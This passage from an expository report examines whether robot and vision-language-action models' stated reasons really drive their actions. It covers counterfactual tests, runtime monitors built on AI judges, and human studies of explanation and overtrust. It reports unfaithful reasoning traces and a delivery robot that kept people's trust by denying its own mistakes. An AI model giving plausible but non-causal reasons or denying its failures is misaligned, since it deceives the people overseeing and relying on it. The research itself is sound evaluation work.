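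When a robot uses rules or a planner, an explanation can come straight from the mechanism that chose the action. The stored condition did trigger the mopping, and the planner that rejected the day room can be rerun to reproduce that decision. A learned policy provides no such explanation, so any account of its behaviour has to be produced separately, through an experiment, a second model or extra text, and may differ from what actually moved the arm. Sado and colleagues noted in 2021 that explanations made after the fact need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision.

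Early work mostly concerned policies that learn by trial and error. Sakai and Nagai wrote in 2021 that the only explanation available from such a policy was that an action should maximise its total reward, from which a user learns almost nothing. They cite two partial remedies. One is to replace the policy with a program that people can read. The other is to split the expected reward by source, so a user can see, for instance, how much came from speed and how much from safety. Recent methods for VLAs fall into three groups.

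**To find out which inputs mattered**, a researcher removes or changes an input and checks whether the behaviour changes. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this inside two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA, by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one part of the network draws on another. They tested the models on simulated household tasks, with 200 attempts per set of tasks. The table gives success rates for two of the four sets, LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) and LIBERO-Goal (varying goals).

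| What the researchers blocked | π0.5, longer tasks | π0.5, varied goals | OpenVLA, longer tasks | OpenVLA, varied goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 58.0% | 74.5% |
| Access to the images while generating movement | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| Access to the text while generating movement | 39.0% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Exchange between images and text beforehand | 0.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

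The last row shows that π0.5 does use its instructions when the goals vary, despite the 96.5%. The instruction had already influenced how the model represented the images, and when the researchers blocked that earlier exchange, the model failed most of the time. The answer to "Which input mattered?" therefore depends on where in the network the researchers block information. The instruction's influence was also rather coarse, since both models often ignored small changes in its meaning.

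A network can fail after such an intervention because the researchers have damaged it. Shi and colleagues checked for this by blocking paths they expected to be unimportant, which lowered performance by at most 1.3 percentage points on average. Their results describe hundreds of attempts, but an injured visitor wants to know about one. An investigator can apply the same idea to a single event by rerunning the policy without the crutches, as in the hospital case. She learns whether the crutches made a difference, but not what the network represented them as.

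Engineers run the policy in many situations, record what it does, and train a simpler stand-in, often a decision tree, to imitate it. They then explain an action by following the tree's branches. Sreedharan and colleagues describe LIME, a well-known variant that fits a simple formula only to cases close to the one in question. Building a stand-in doesn't require access to the policy's weights, so an outside assessor can do it by testing the robot.

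However, a stand-in can predict every action correctly and still give the wrong reason. If everyone in the test recordings wears a white coat, a tree that predicts slowing for people and a tree that predicts slowing for white coats will fit the recordings equally well. If the policy in fact responds to white coats, an engineer who picked the first tree will tell the hospital that the robot slows down for people, but the robot may drive straight at a visitor in a raincoat. Love and colleagues warn that a stand-in may attribute an action to something that merely accompanies the real cause, and that it may propose alternatives that could never occur. The best protection against the first error is to test cases where only one of the two candidate reasons is present, here a person without a white coat and a white coat on a hook.

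**Reading internal features.** A single internal value of a policy may contribute to many concepts, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express those values as features, only a few of which are active at a time. They look at the scenes that activate each feature and give it a name such as "gripper closed". They then turn the feature up or down, which is called steering, and watch whether the movement changes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) traces this line of work on VLAs back to 2025, when *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) introduced steering through internal representations. The work has continued into this autumn with *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026).

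Steering is essential here because, as Shi and colleagues observe, studies of internal representations reveal what information a model holds, but not whether it uses that information to act. A robot could accurately represent a person in its path and still drive on. The names given to features are also human interpretations, and they can oversimplify. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* mentions a known problem in models that handle both pictures and text, where some features respond to only one of the two. An investigator who looked only at the feature for the word "cup" could miss that the model had recognised the cup in the picture. The method also needs full access to the weights, so outsiders can apply it to an open model like π0.5 but would need the maker's help with a closed one.

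### Text that a VLA writes before it acts

Some VLAs produce a reasoning trace, for example "The cup is to the left of the sink. Next, move the gripper to the cup." To train them, developers take recorded demonstrations, which contain images, an instruction and movements, and add text to each one, such as the overall plan, the current step and the positions of objects. People who steer a robot arm seldom narrate what they are doing, so another AI model often writes this text from the finished recording. The developers then train the VLA to produce the text and then the movement. In use, the VLA generates the text a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece becomes input for everything it generates afterwards, including the movement.

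Other models produce much less text. According to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), π0.5 first generates a decision about what to do, piece by piece, and then generates a short sequence of movements all at once. If the decision is "pick up the plate", a user knows what the robot is doing but not why it chose the plate.

Because a trace is written before the action, it can influence the action, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But it may not, because the part of the network that generates movement usually still has access to the images and may rely on them alone. If another model wrote the training text after the fact, the VLA has learned to give sensible reasons for such a scene rather than to report its own processing. A trace may also be a little out of date, because writing takes time and developers may let the robot make several movements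 before it writes again. An assessor should not accept a trace as the reason until somebody has changed the text and checked whether the movement changes too.

### A language model that narrates from the log

The easiest way to answer "why?" is to give a general-purpose language model the robot's log, and perhaps its program, and have it write a reply. Love and colleagues describe several such systems. One gives the model a behaviour tree, its current state and any assumptions that no longer hold. Another gives it behaviour rules, execution logs and a profile of the user, so that the answer suits that person. People can ask these systems almost any question in their own words, which they can't do with the tree search or the planner.

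A language model that explains a robot's action did not choose that action. If the log of the hospital collision contained only inputs and outputs, a model might write "I kept my speed because I judged that there was enough room." That explanation fits the log, but the log would also fit a program that had frozen. The model fills the gap with the most likely explanation, and the reader can't tell which parts come from the log. Love and colleagues report that their search outperformed a language model on correctness and speed. They also cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones built from a template.

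A safer design takes the reason from the trace or the planner and uses the language model only to put it into words, so an assessor can compare each sentence with the entry behind it. This isn't possible for a robot whose policy is a single neural network, because it has no component that can supply a reason. Before accepting any "why" function, a buyer should ask the maker which component selects the reason, and have the robot show the log entries its answer is based on.

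## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose a hospital delivery robot controlled by a VLA writes "A person on crutches is ahead, so I will slow down", and then slows down. To find out whether the text influenced the movement or merely accompanied it, an assessor has to experiment:

1. Find out whether the part of the network that generates movement receives the text at all. If it doesn't, the text can't have influenced the movement.
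2. Replay a recorded moment with the same images, instruction and random numbers, and put the robot's own text back in by hand. If the movement changes, the editing tool itself is disturbing the robot.
3. Keep the scene fixed and edit the reason, for example to "The corridor is clear, so I will keep my speed." Check whether the robot still slows down.
4. Remove the person from the images, and let the robot write a new reason and choose a new movement. Check whether both change.
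5. Repeat the edit and the removal in many scenes.

A nurse or an investigator usually wants to know whether the robot slowed down because of the person, which can be tested by removing him from the scene. Editing the robot's stated reason only shows whether the text affects the movement. A robot could ignore its own text and still have slowed down because of the person. Its stated reason would then be true, but only because the same images happened to produce both the text and the movement, and in the next scene the text might not match the movement.

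A single scene can mislead because a robot may have two reasons for an action, each enough on its own. If there is also a blind corner behind the man, the robot may slow down with or without him, even though the reason it gave was real.

### Separating meaning from wording

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues reported both experiments on driving VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They left out one model, OmniDrive, because its path planner does not use the reasoning text, which means the model fails at the first step.

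A network can react to any change in its input, even one that makes no difference to a reader. Manalu and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase each reason, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit. In simplified notation, for each scene:

effect of meaning = D(edited, original) − D(reworded, original)

"Original" is the path the model plans with its own text, "edited" is the path after an edit that changes the text's meaning, and "reworded" is the path after a paraphrase. D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If the edit moves the path by 50 centimetres and the paraphrase moves it by 40, the change in meaning accounts for only 10 centimetres. A negative result means that the paraphrase moved the path more than the edit did.

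A ten-centimetre shift in the path may be large for one model but small for another whose path changes readily. Manalu and colleagues therefore blanked each model's cameras and used the resulting shift in its path as a baseline. An effect of 20% means the edit moved the path a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

This percentage is useful for comparing models but is a poor pass mark. A car that passes a parked truck on the right instead of the left may have to shift its path by only a metre or two, so even a model that followed its text perfectly could score low. The distance also doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

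### Edited reasons in four driving models

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 recorded driving events from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives the average shift of the planned path in centimetres. The three text columns give the shift after subtracting the paraphrase effect.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
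|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 45 | 20 | 1 | 237 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 18 | −2 | 2 | 241 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 67 | 26 | 11 | 258 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 22 | 48 | 7 | 324 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.5 | 64 | 48 | 328 |

The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION seem to depend on having some text, but mostly not on what it means. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved their paths by an average of 15.65% of the blanking response, while changing its meaning moved them by only 3.26%. Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, planned almost the same path without any text, but the three types of change in meaning that the researchers tried moved its path by 14.48% to 19.46% of the blanking response. Its text can therefore influence the path without being necessary for it. Of the three types, only rewriting the decision clearly moved Alpamayo-R1's path.

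In the removal experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had cited from the camera images. They did this 425 times across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They also checked for traces that could still reveal the object, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. The models' new reasons no longer cited the erased object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occurred.

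They also compared stated and planned directions without editing anything. When AutoVLA's text gave a direction of left or right, its planned path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. The two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is no better than chance. So AutoVLA's text describes its direction well but has little influence on it. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence, even though it describes the direction badly.

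The Alpamayo figures may be partly an artefact of the measurement, which used the side where the path ended. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a car that nudged left within its lane, as its text had stated, but ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading because the road curved. A count based on end points would record this as a contradiction.

### When text and movement agree without influence

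ORION shows most clearly why an assessor can't rely on agreement alone. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, June 2026), a study from Uber, tested ORION and the same two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator. The study first checked whether the stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down matched the planned movement. ORION's text matched in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5's rate fell as low as 13% in one scenario, partly because its text kept calling for braking after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

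When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text, the ranking reversed. They first reinserted each model's own text, which left the path essentially unchanged, so the editing tool did not cause the later changes. Text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made ORION plan a path about 0.2 metres longer over the next three seconds, which means it sped up. A text that ORION had written before braking shortened the path by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION was reacting to something in the text other than its meaning. Manalu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different edits on recorded scenes, which makes it fairly secure.

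Alpamayo 1.5 changed its path in the direction the text implied. Text about a blocked lane shortened it over two seconds by 35 to 39 centimetres, and text about a clear road lengthened it by 8 centimetres. These small changes add up as the car keeps replanning. After 5.9 seconds of continuous driving with text about a stopped car, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Nguyen and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds on the text's influence, because Alpamayo learned from real roads and the simulator's unfamiliar images probably weakened its vision. Contrary text affected the car when the obstacle was less prominent, but not when a stopped car filled the lane.

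Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain in general terms why consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They divide a trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, which the planned path then follows. They make five comparisons:

- the images with the description;
- the description with the justification;
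- the justification with the decision;
- the decision with the path;
- the justification with the path.

If each stage produces the next, all five pairs must match, so a mismatch is evidence against faithfulness. But a network can also compute the path directly from the images and generate a matching account of it, in which case all five pairs will still match.

The claim that consistency is necessary depends on two strong assumptions: that the judge never errs, and that the images influence the movement only through the text. But in Alpamayo and many other VLAs, the part that generates movement also has access to the images. An assessor can reasonably ask only that the stated reason affected the movement, even if other things did too.

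Better driving doesn't guarantee better reasons either. Foutter and colleagues (July 2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples, one trained on demonstrations and the other further trained by trial and error. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The further training improved the paths most reliably where it had also improved the reasoning. But it often improved them where neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and even where the earlier version's reasoning was better.

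They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to make the five comparisons. On 250 held-out examples, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87%. They used its scores as a reward to train a driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of that model's traces passed all five comparisons, against 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The first model's average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. The gain in consistency is probably real but may be overstated, because Google's Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and evaluated the results.

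In a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The stated reason and the path were both appropriate, and for the same cause, in 7.6% of cases for their model and 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Both models did badly, and the difference of about five scenes against three is too small to show that training for consistency helps with rare hazards.

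Asking a model about causes in the scene is not a substitute for these experiments. In September 2026, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models on 7,285 questions. The questions distinguish things that affect the car now, such as a green light, from things that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing, and from irrelevant things, such as a parked car. The best model, which was general-purpose, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four models did worse than guessing.

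Across the 13 models, correct answers and accurate paths were practically uncorrelated (r = −0.1), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. More importantly, a correct answer shows what a model can work out when asked, which may not be what determined the car's path. Chembu and colleagues also supply 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, for example with a red light instead of a green one. When the researchers described such a change in words, most models either overreacted or kept roughly to their original path.

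### A robot arm that follows its text, up to a point

The best evidence that a robot uses the text it writes comes from a simulated arm controlled by DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short text before each run of ten movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave it ten tasks in the same tabletop scene, such as turning on a stove. They then changed the object in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", but still counted only the original task as a success.

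| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success in 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Wrong | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | The text it writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3% |

Supplying the correct text recovered 47.8 percentage points of success. All ten tasks improved, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. The images can't explain this, because the scene was the same for all ten tasks and only the inserted text still identified the right task. Wrong text can also spoil a movement that would otherwise have been right.

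Success was still 38.0 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues report that they had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction probably still influenced the arm despite the correct text. They also never tested the wrong instruction without any text, so some of the recovery may come from removing a misleading text rather than supplying a correct one.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a very different result with a version of the same model. They left the instruction intact and replaced the text in 100 attempts at simulated household tasks. The arm succeeded in 86% of attempts with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences is statistically significant, though a real effect of up to about ten points could go undetected in a sample of this size.

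They also compared the intentions to grasp or release stated in the text with what the gripper then did. The gripper moved in the stated direction after 9.0% of these statements, in the opposite direction after 14.9%, and hardly at all after the rest. The cases with little movement prove little, since an arm may need several runs of movement to reach a cup before it can grasp it. But when the gripper did move, the text was wrong more often than right, so it isn't a reliable explanation of the grip.

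These two results are compatible, because the text adds little when a correct instruction already names the goal, but is the only source of the right goal when the instruction is wrong. DeepThinkVLA's text therefore seems to influence which object the arm reaches for, but does not reliably influence the timing of the grip. An assessor should test each kind of statement separately, because a robot's stated reason for choosing a cup may be real even if its stated reason for letting go of the cup is not.

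### Why the results differ

The models connect text to movement in different ways. AutoVLA generates text and movement in one continuous sequence. ORION condenses its reasoning into a single internal signal for a separate planner, and Alpamayo's movement generator draws on the images and the internal values behind the text. These designs may explain part of the difference, but a direct connection isn't enough, since AutoVLA has one and its movement still responds weakly to the text's meaning.

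Training seems to matter too. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture. In the simulator, text about a blocked lane shortened Alpamayo R1's path by only 4 to 7 centimetres, compared with 35 to 39 for Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues credit the newer model's additional training, which rewarded agreement between text and movement. But Alpamayo 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger underlying model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. DeepThinkVLA had similar training, and the text still had no effect on its gripper.

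Such rewards may also make models worse at answering causal questions. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving VLAs with the general-purpose models that share their language component. The driving models scored 2.3 to 33.7 percentage points lower on causal questions. Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest drop, which they attribute to rewards that tie reasoning to familiar paths. The evidence from four pairs is only suggestive, and they counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the gap may come from formatting.

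How much a model relies on its text probably depends a good deal on the task. On a road, the images usually show what to do, so a model can drive well without using its text. In Trinh and colleagues' tabletop scene, all ten goals were possible, and the images alone couldn't determine which one to pursue. They found that altering the text had much less effect in three other sets of tasks, where the scene gives more indication of what to do.

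This may also explain the contradictory findings about Alpamayo-1.5. In a side experiment, Chembu and colleagues gave the model several incompatible reasons, and its path did not change at all. But they used a single scene, and the images may have left only one sensible path, whatever reason the model was given. The larger experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Manalu and colleagues deserve more weight.

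Karnik and colleagues corrected Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text instead of spoiling it. They trained a second model to detect reasoning that was going wrong and steer it towards better wording, which raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method also made DeepThinkVLA's text more accurate, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

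### Checks while the robot is running

An assessor can run these experiments before the robot goes into service. Once in use, the robot can't stop to try out false reasons, but it can compare each reason with the scene and with its planned movement.

Yu and colleagues tested 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators found 50 of the texts unreliable, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Texts about keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but texts about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Among the 100 reliable texts, the path did not match the stated manoeuvre in 26 cases.

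They then built monitors to find those 26 automatically. The best monitor gives an AI judge the text, the planned path and the path's position relative to the lanes on a detailed map, so that the judge doesn't mistake a bend in the road for a lane change.

| AI judge | Mismatches caught, of 26 | Matching pairs wrongly flagged, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
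| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

With Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.82. This score combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The car makes a new plan ten times a second. Only Jev 1.14 nearly keeps up, but it raises many false alarms. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

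Mismatches also warn of danger. Annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. The monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 7 of these 9 unsafe paths, while simple safety monitors that ignored the text flagged at most 4. The Claude monitor also raised 18 false alarms on the 91 safe paths. A maker could accept that false-alarm rate for marking plans for later review, but not for emergency braking. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss the other two unsafe paths, because those paths matched the text.

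The monitor also needs reliable texts to start from, which Yu and colleagues had people select by hand. Karnik and colleagues trained a model that could do part of this work by checking the reasoning against the images. It agreed with an AI judge on 88.9% of driving traces and caught 86.4% of those the judge marked incorrect. On a smaller sample labelled by a second AI judge, it caught only 71.2% of the incorrect traces.

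A robot with both monitors could detect text that misdescribes the corridor or doesn't match what the wheels are doing. Neither monitor can detect text that matches the movement but has no influence on it. ORION's stated intentions would pass the comparison with its movement most of the time.

### What a pass and a fail mean

If a robot passes both experiments, with the paraphrase control and the reinserted text in place, the assessor may conclude that the stated reasons affect its movement in scenes like those tested. The reasons may still be incomplete or wrong about the scene. If a robot slows down because it wrongly detects a person, and says so, it has given its real reason despite the error in perception. The result holds only for the software version tested and the kinds of statement edited. To explain a particular accident, an investigator still has to edit the reason and remove the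 cited object in a replay of that moment.

A failed test needs more careful interpretation, because editing the trace may have no effect when the images leave the robot only one option. The assessor should include scenes with a real choice, such as two clear corridors that lead to the same ward. If changing the trace's meaning still has no more effect than rewording it, the trace is not evidence of why the robot moved, however convincing people find it, and an accident report should not cite its stated reason as the cause. The robot may still be safe, and the trace may still describe the corridor accurately.

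An outsider can alter what the robot's cameras see, but editing its written reasons requires access to the software that runs after it writes them and before it moves. A buyer should secure that access in the contract or have an independent laboratory use it. If the maker refuses both, the buyer should treat the robot's stated reasons as untested.

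## Presenting explanations and testing whether people understand them

Even a true explanation is of little use to a nurse if she hears it too late, can't follow it or draws the wrong conclusion from it. Someone has to decide what the robot tells people, when, how much, in what form, and whether it waits to be asked. Researchers have tested most of these choices on people, though usually in simulators and with small groups. They have asked people how they felt about an explanation more often than they have checked what people understood.

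### The action, the reason, or both

A delivery robot that is about to stop can announce the action ("I am stopping"), the reason ("There is a bed in the way") or both. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested these options on 64 students, who drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The car braked by itself when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker appeared. One group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the last heard nothing.

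Students who heard only the action drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both messages drove best, running over the edge 1.06 times on average, but had the most negative feelings about the drive. Students who heard only the reason felt best about the drive but drove no better than students who heard nothing.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" encourages drivers to leave everything to the car, while the combined message gives them too much to process at once. The messages had a significant effect on only one of six measures of safe driving, running over the edge of the road, so the result needs replicating. It still gives buyers reason to be careful with satisfaction surveys, because drivers drove most safely with the message they liked least.

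### Before or after the action

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied when a car explained its actions. The 32 participants each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated car that did all the driving. In one drive the car gave no explanations. In another it gave its reason seven seconds before acting, for example "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead", and in another it did so within a second after acting. In the remaining drive it gave its reason in advance and then asked permission to act.

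Participants gave the highest trust ratings to the car that gave its explanation in advance. An explanation after the event did not have this effect, and when the researchers averaged the ratings for early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they put the car that asked above the cars that explained late or not at all.

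Each version of the car met a different set of incidents, which may explain some of the difference between the versions. The car also behaved reasonably every time, so the higher trust was deserved, but the experiment can't show whether an early explanation would also have made people trust a bad decision.

A hospital robot moving at 0.8 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in seven seconds, and its plan may change on the way. It can announce a planned detour seven seconds ahead, but not a sudden stop. A late explanation can still be useful, because someone who has just seen the robot swerve may want to know why, even if the answer doesn't make her trust it more. Du and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations after the event left trust unchanged but made drivers feel that they understood the system better.

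### How much to say, and in what form

People do not always notice when a robot gives them more detail. In *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*, Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2023) built three levels of information into a robot that leads arm exercises. At the lowest level, the robot named each exercise, explained it and counted repetitions. The middle level added the reason for choosing a particular exercise, and the highest added an outline of the whole session and what to expect from it. In a pilot study, 51 students could not reliably tell the three levels apart.

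The researchers then dropped the middle level and tested the other two with 21 residents of a facility for independent older adults. The residents found the robot more useful and easier to use at the highest level. But the robot's behaviour also differed between the two levels. At the highest level it adjusted the number of repetitions to the person's performance, and at the lowest it picked the number at random. The residents may therefore have preferred the better training rather than the explanations.

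Long explanations are a problem when a robot speaks them aloud. A nurse with a patient waiting, for example, will walk away from a two-minute answer. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language models can be wordy and interrupt what people are doing, especially in groups, and they recommend combining speech with gestures and other signals.

A display can convey more information than speech without delaying anyone. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested a display on people who knew nothing about the robot. The small tracked robot roamed a pen looking for humans. Its software had six "drives", or possible goals, such as avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save the battery. A screen showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted whichever was active, and nobody explained the diagram to the viewers.

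In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the diagram. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre watched the robot itself, with the screen sometimes on and sometimes off. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know which group each person was in scored the answers for accuracy.

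| Result | Video only | Video and diagram | Robot only | Robot and diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The diagram nearly doubled accuracy both times. Part of this gain may have come from viewers repeating on-screen labels such as "Detect Human". This hardly matters for a passer-by, because a display is useful if she can read the answer from it. Even so, accuracy stayed well below 6, and some people with scientific or technical degrees had odd theories. One thought that the robot was mapping the area and might then throw something into a bucket.

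Speech can work about as well as a screen. In Wortham and Rogers's *The Muttering Robot*, a robot spoke its decisions aloud as it made them, and observers' understanding improved by a similar amount. Wortham's thesis, *Using other minds*, reports gains from both forms in a larger international sample recruited online. A buyer can therefore choose whichever suits the setting, such as a screen for a ward at night or speech for a patient who can't see, but a robot that has to serve everyone needs both.

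All of these displays and voices reported drives that the robot's software actually used to choose its actions. A robot with a learned policy may have no such list of drives, and a diagram added to it would first have to pass the tests of faithfulness. None of these experiments used an interactive simulation, although IEEE 7001 includes one at user level 2. In a simulation, staff can practise dealing with a blocked corridor or a dead battery before they meet one on the ward.

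### Whether to wait for a question

A robot that explains everything it does will soon annoy the people who work beside it, but if it explains itself only when asked, people who don't know they can ask will get no explanation. In *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues sort explanations into three kinds: information before use, such as a handbook or training; measures that make the robot clearer while it works; and extra information on request. They applied their method in a geriatric unit, where researchers operated a prototype by remote control for four hours a day over seven days.

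The design team fills in a table with one row for each situation in which a person meets the robot. In each row, it writes down what that person may not understand, for example "Why is the robot doing that?". It scores from 0 to 5 how often the situation is likely to occur and how serious the confusion would be. The average of the two scores sets the priority. In the last columns, the team records which of the three kinds of explanation will deal with the problem.

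Averaging the two scores is risky for safety, because a confusing beep that occurs constantly and harms nobody (5 and 1) gets the same priority of 3 as a rare moment when a patient may step into the robot's path (1 and 5). Gebellí and colleagues mention taking the higher score as an alternative, and an assessor should insist on this wherever someone could get hurt.

In a hospital, the robot should tell people, without being asked, whatever they need to know to avoid harm or do their jobs, such as "Reversing" or "I can't reach room 12 because the door is locked". It can wait until someone asks before explaining ordinary choices, such as the order of its deliveries. Visitors are unlikely to know what to ask, so the information they need has to be visible or audible from the start.

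### Explaining a failure

Robots also have to explain themselves when something goes wrong. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares responses a delivery robot can give after a failure. The paper treats a person's trust as either high or low and estimates the probability that it switches after each event.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, high trust stayed high with a probability of 1 after a successful delivery. After a failure with a long explanation, that probability was 0.74, and low trust recovered with a probability of 0.1. Short explanations were slightly better at preserving high trust but did not repair low trust. The robot preserved high trust best by denying that it had made a mistake. According to the paper, the denial led people to blame something else.

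A maker that tuned its robot's messages only for trust would therefore end up with a robot that denies its mistakes. A denial doesn't meet the understandability requirement, even if people respond well to it, because it hides the reason for the failure. An assessor who sees trust rise after failures should read the messages that produced the rise.

A robot's actions also affect trust more than what it says. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on tasks modelled on construction work. Their trust rose quickly when the robot succeeded and fell sharply when it failed. Facial and spoken expressions after an error mostly restored trust in a delivery task, but only partly restored it in an information-gathering task.

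### Following a robot that is wrong

The greater danger is overtrust, trusting a robot more than its performance justifies. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) describes the best-known demonstration, an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues. A robot led each participant to a meeting room. For some participants it performed badly on the way, and several saw it stop moving and heard from an experimenter that it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to come in.

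All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers acknowledged that some may not have believed in the fire and others may have wanted to be polite or to finish the experiment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. But *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a later experiment with 112 people, in which the researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning. About 95% of participants followed the robot to a distant and less familiar exit.

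The robot in Robinette's experiment did not explain itself, and explanations can make the problem worse. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot pointed one way while a computer-generated crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. Robinette's group had earlier tested whether a robot could regain people's trust after guiding them badly. An attempt straight after the error failed, but people followed the robot again if it told them during the emergency that its route was faster than the marked exits, a claim they had no way to check.

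Overtrust also occurs outside emergencies. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examines what people do when a family healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. Participants most often assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Many of those who suspected a malfunction or third-party interference were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation, whether its messages were high or low in transparency.

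In the healthcare experiment, many participants followed the robot even though they already had a reason to doubt it, so more information from the same robot was unlikely to help. This counts against the common hope that mutual understanding between people and robots can turn blind trust into justified trust, as Mazzola and colleagues argue it can. It may, but only if what people learn gives them a reason to doubt the robot when they should.

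### What reduces overtrust

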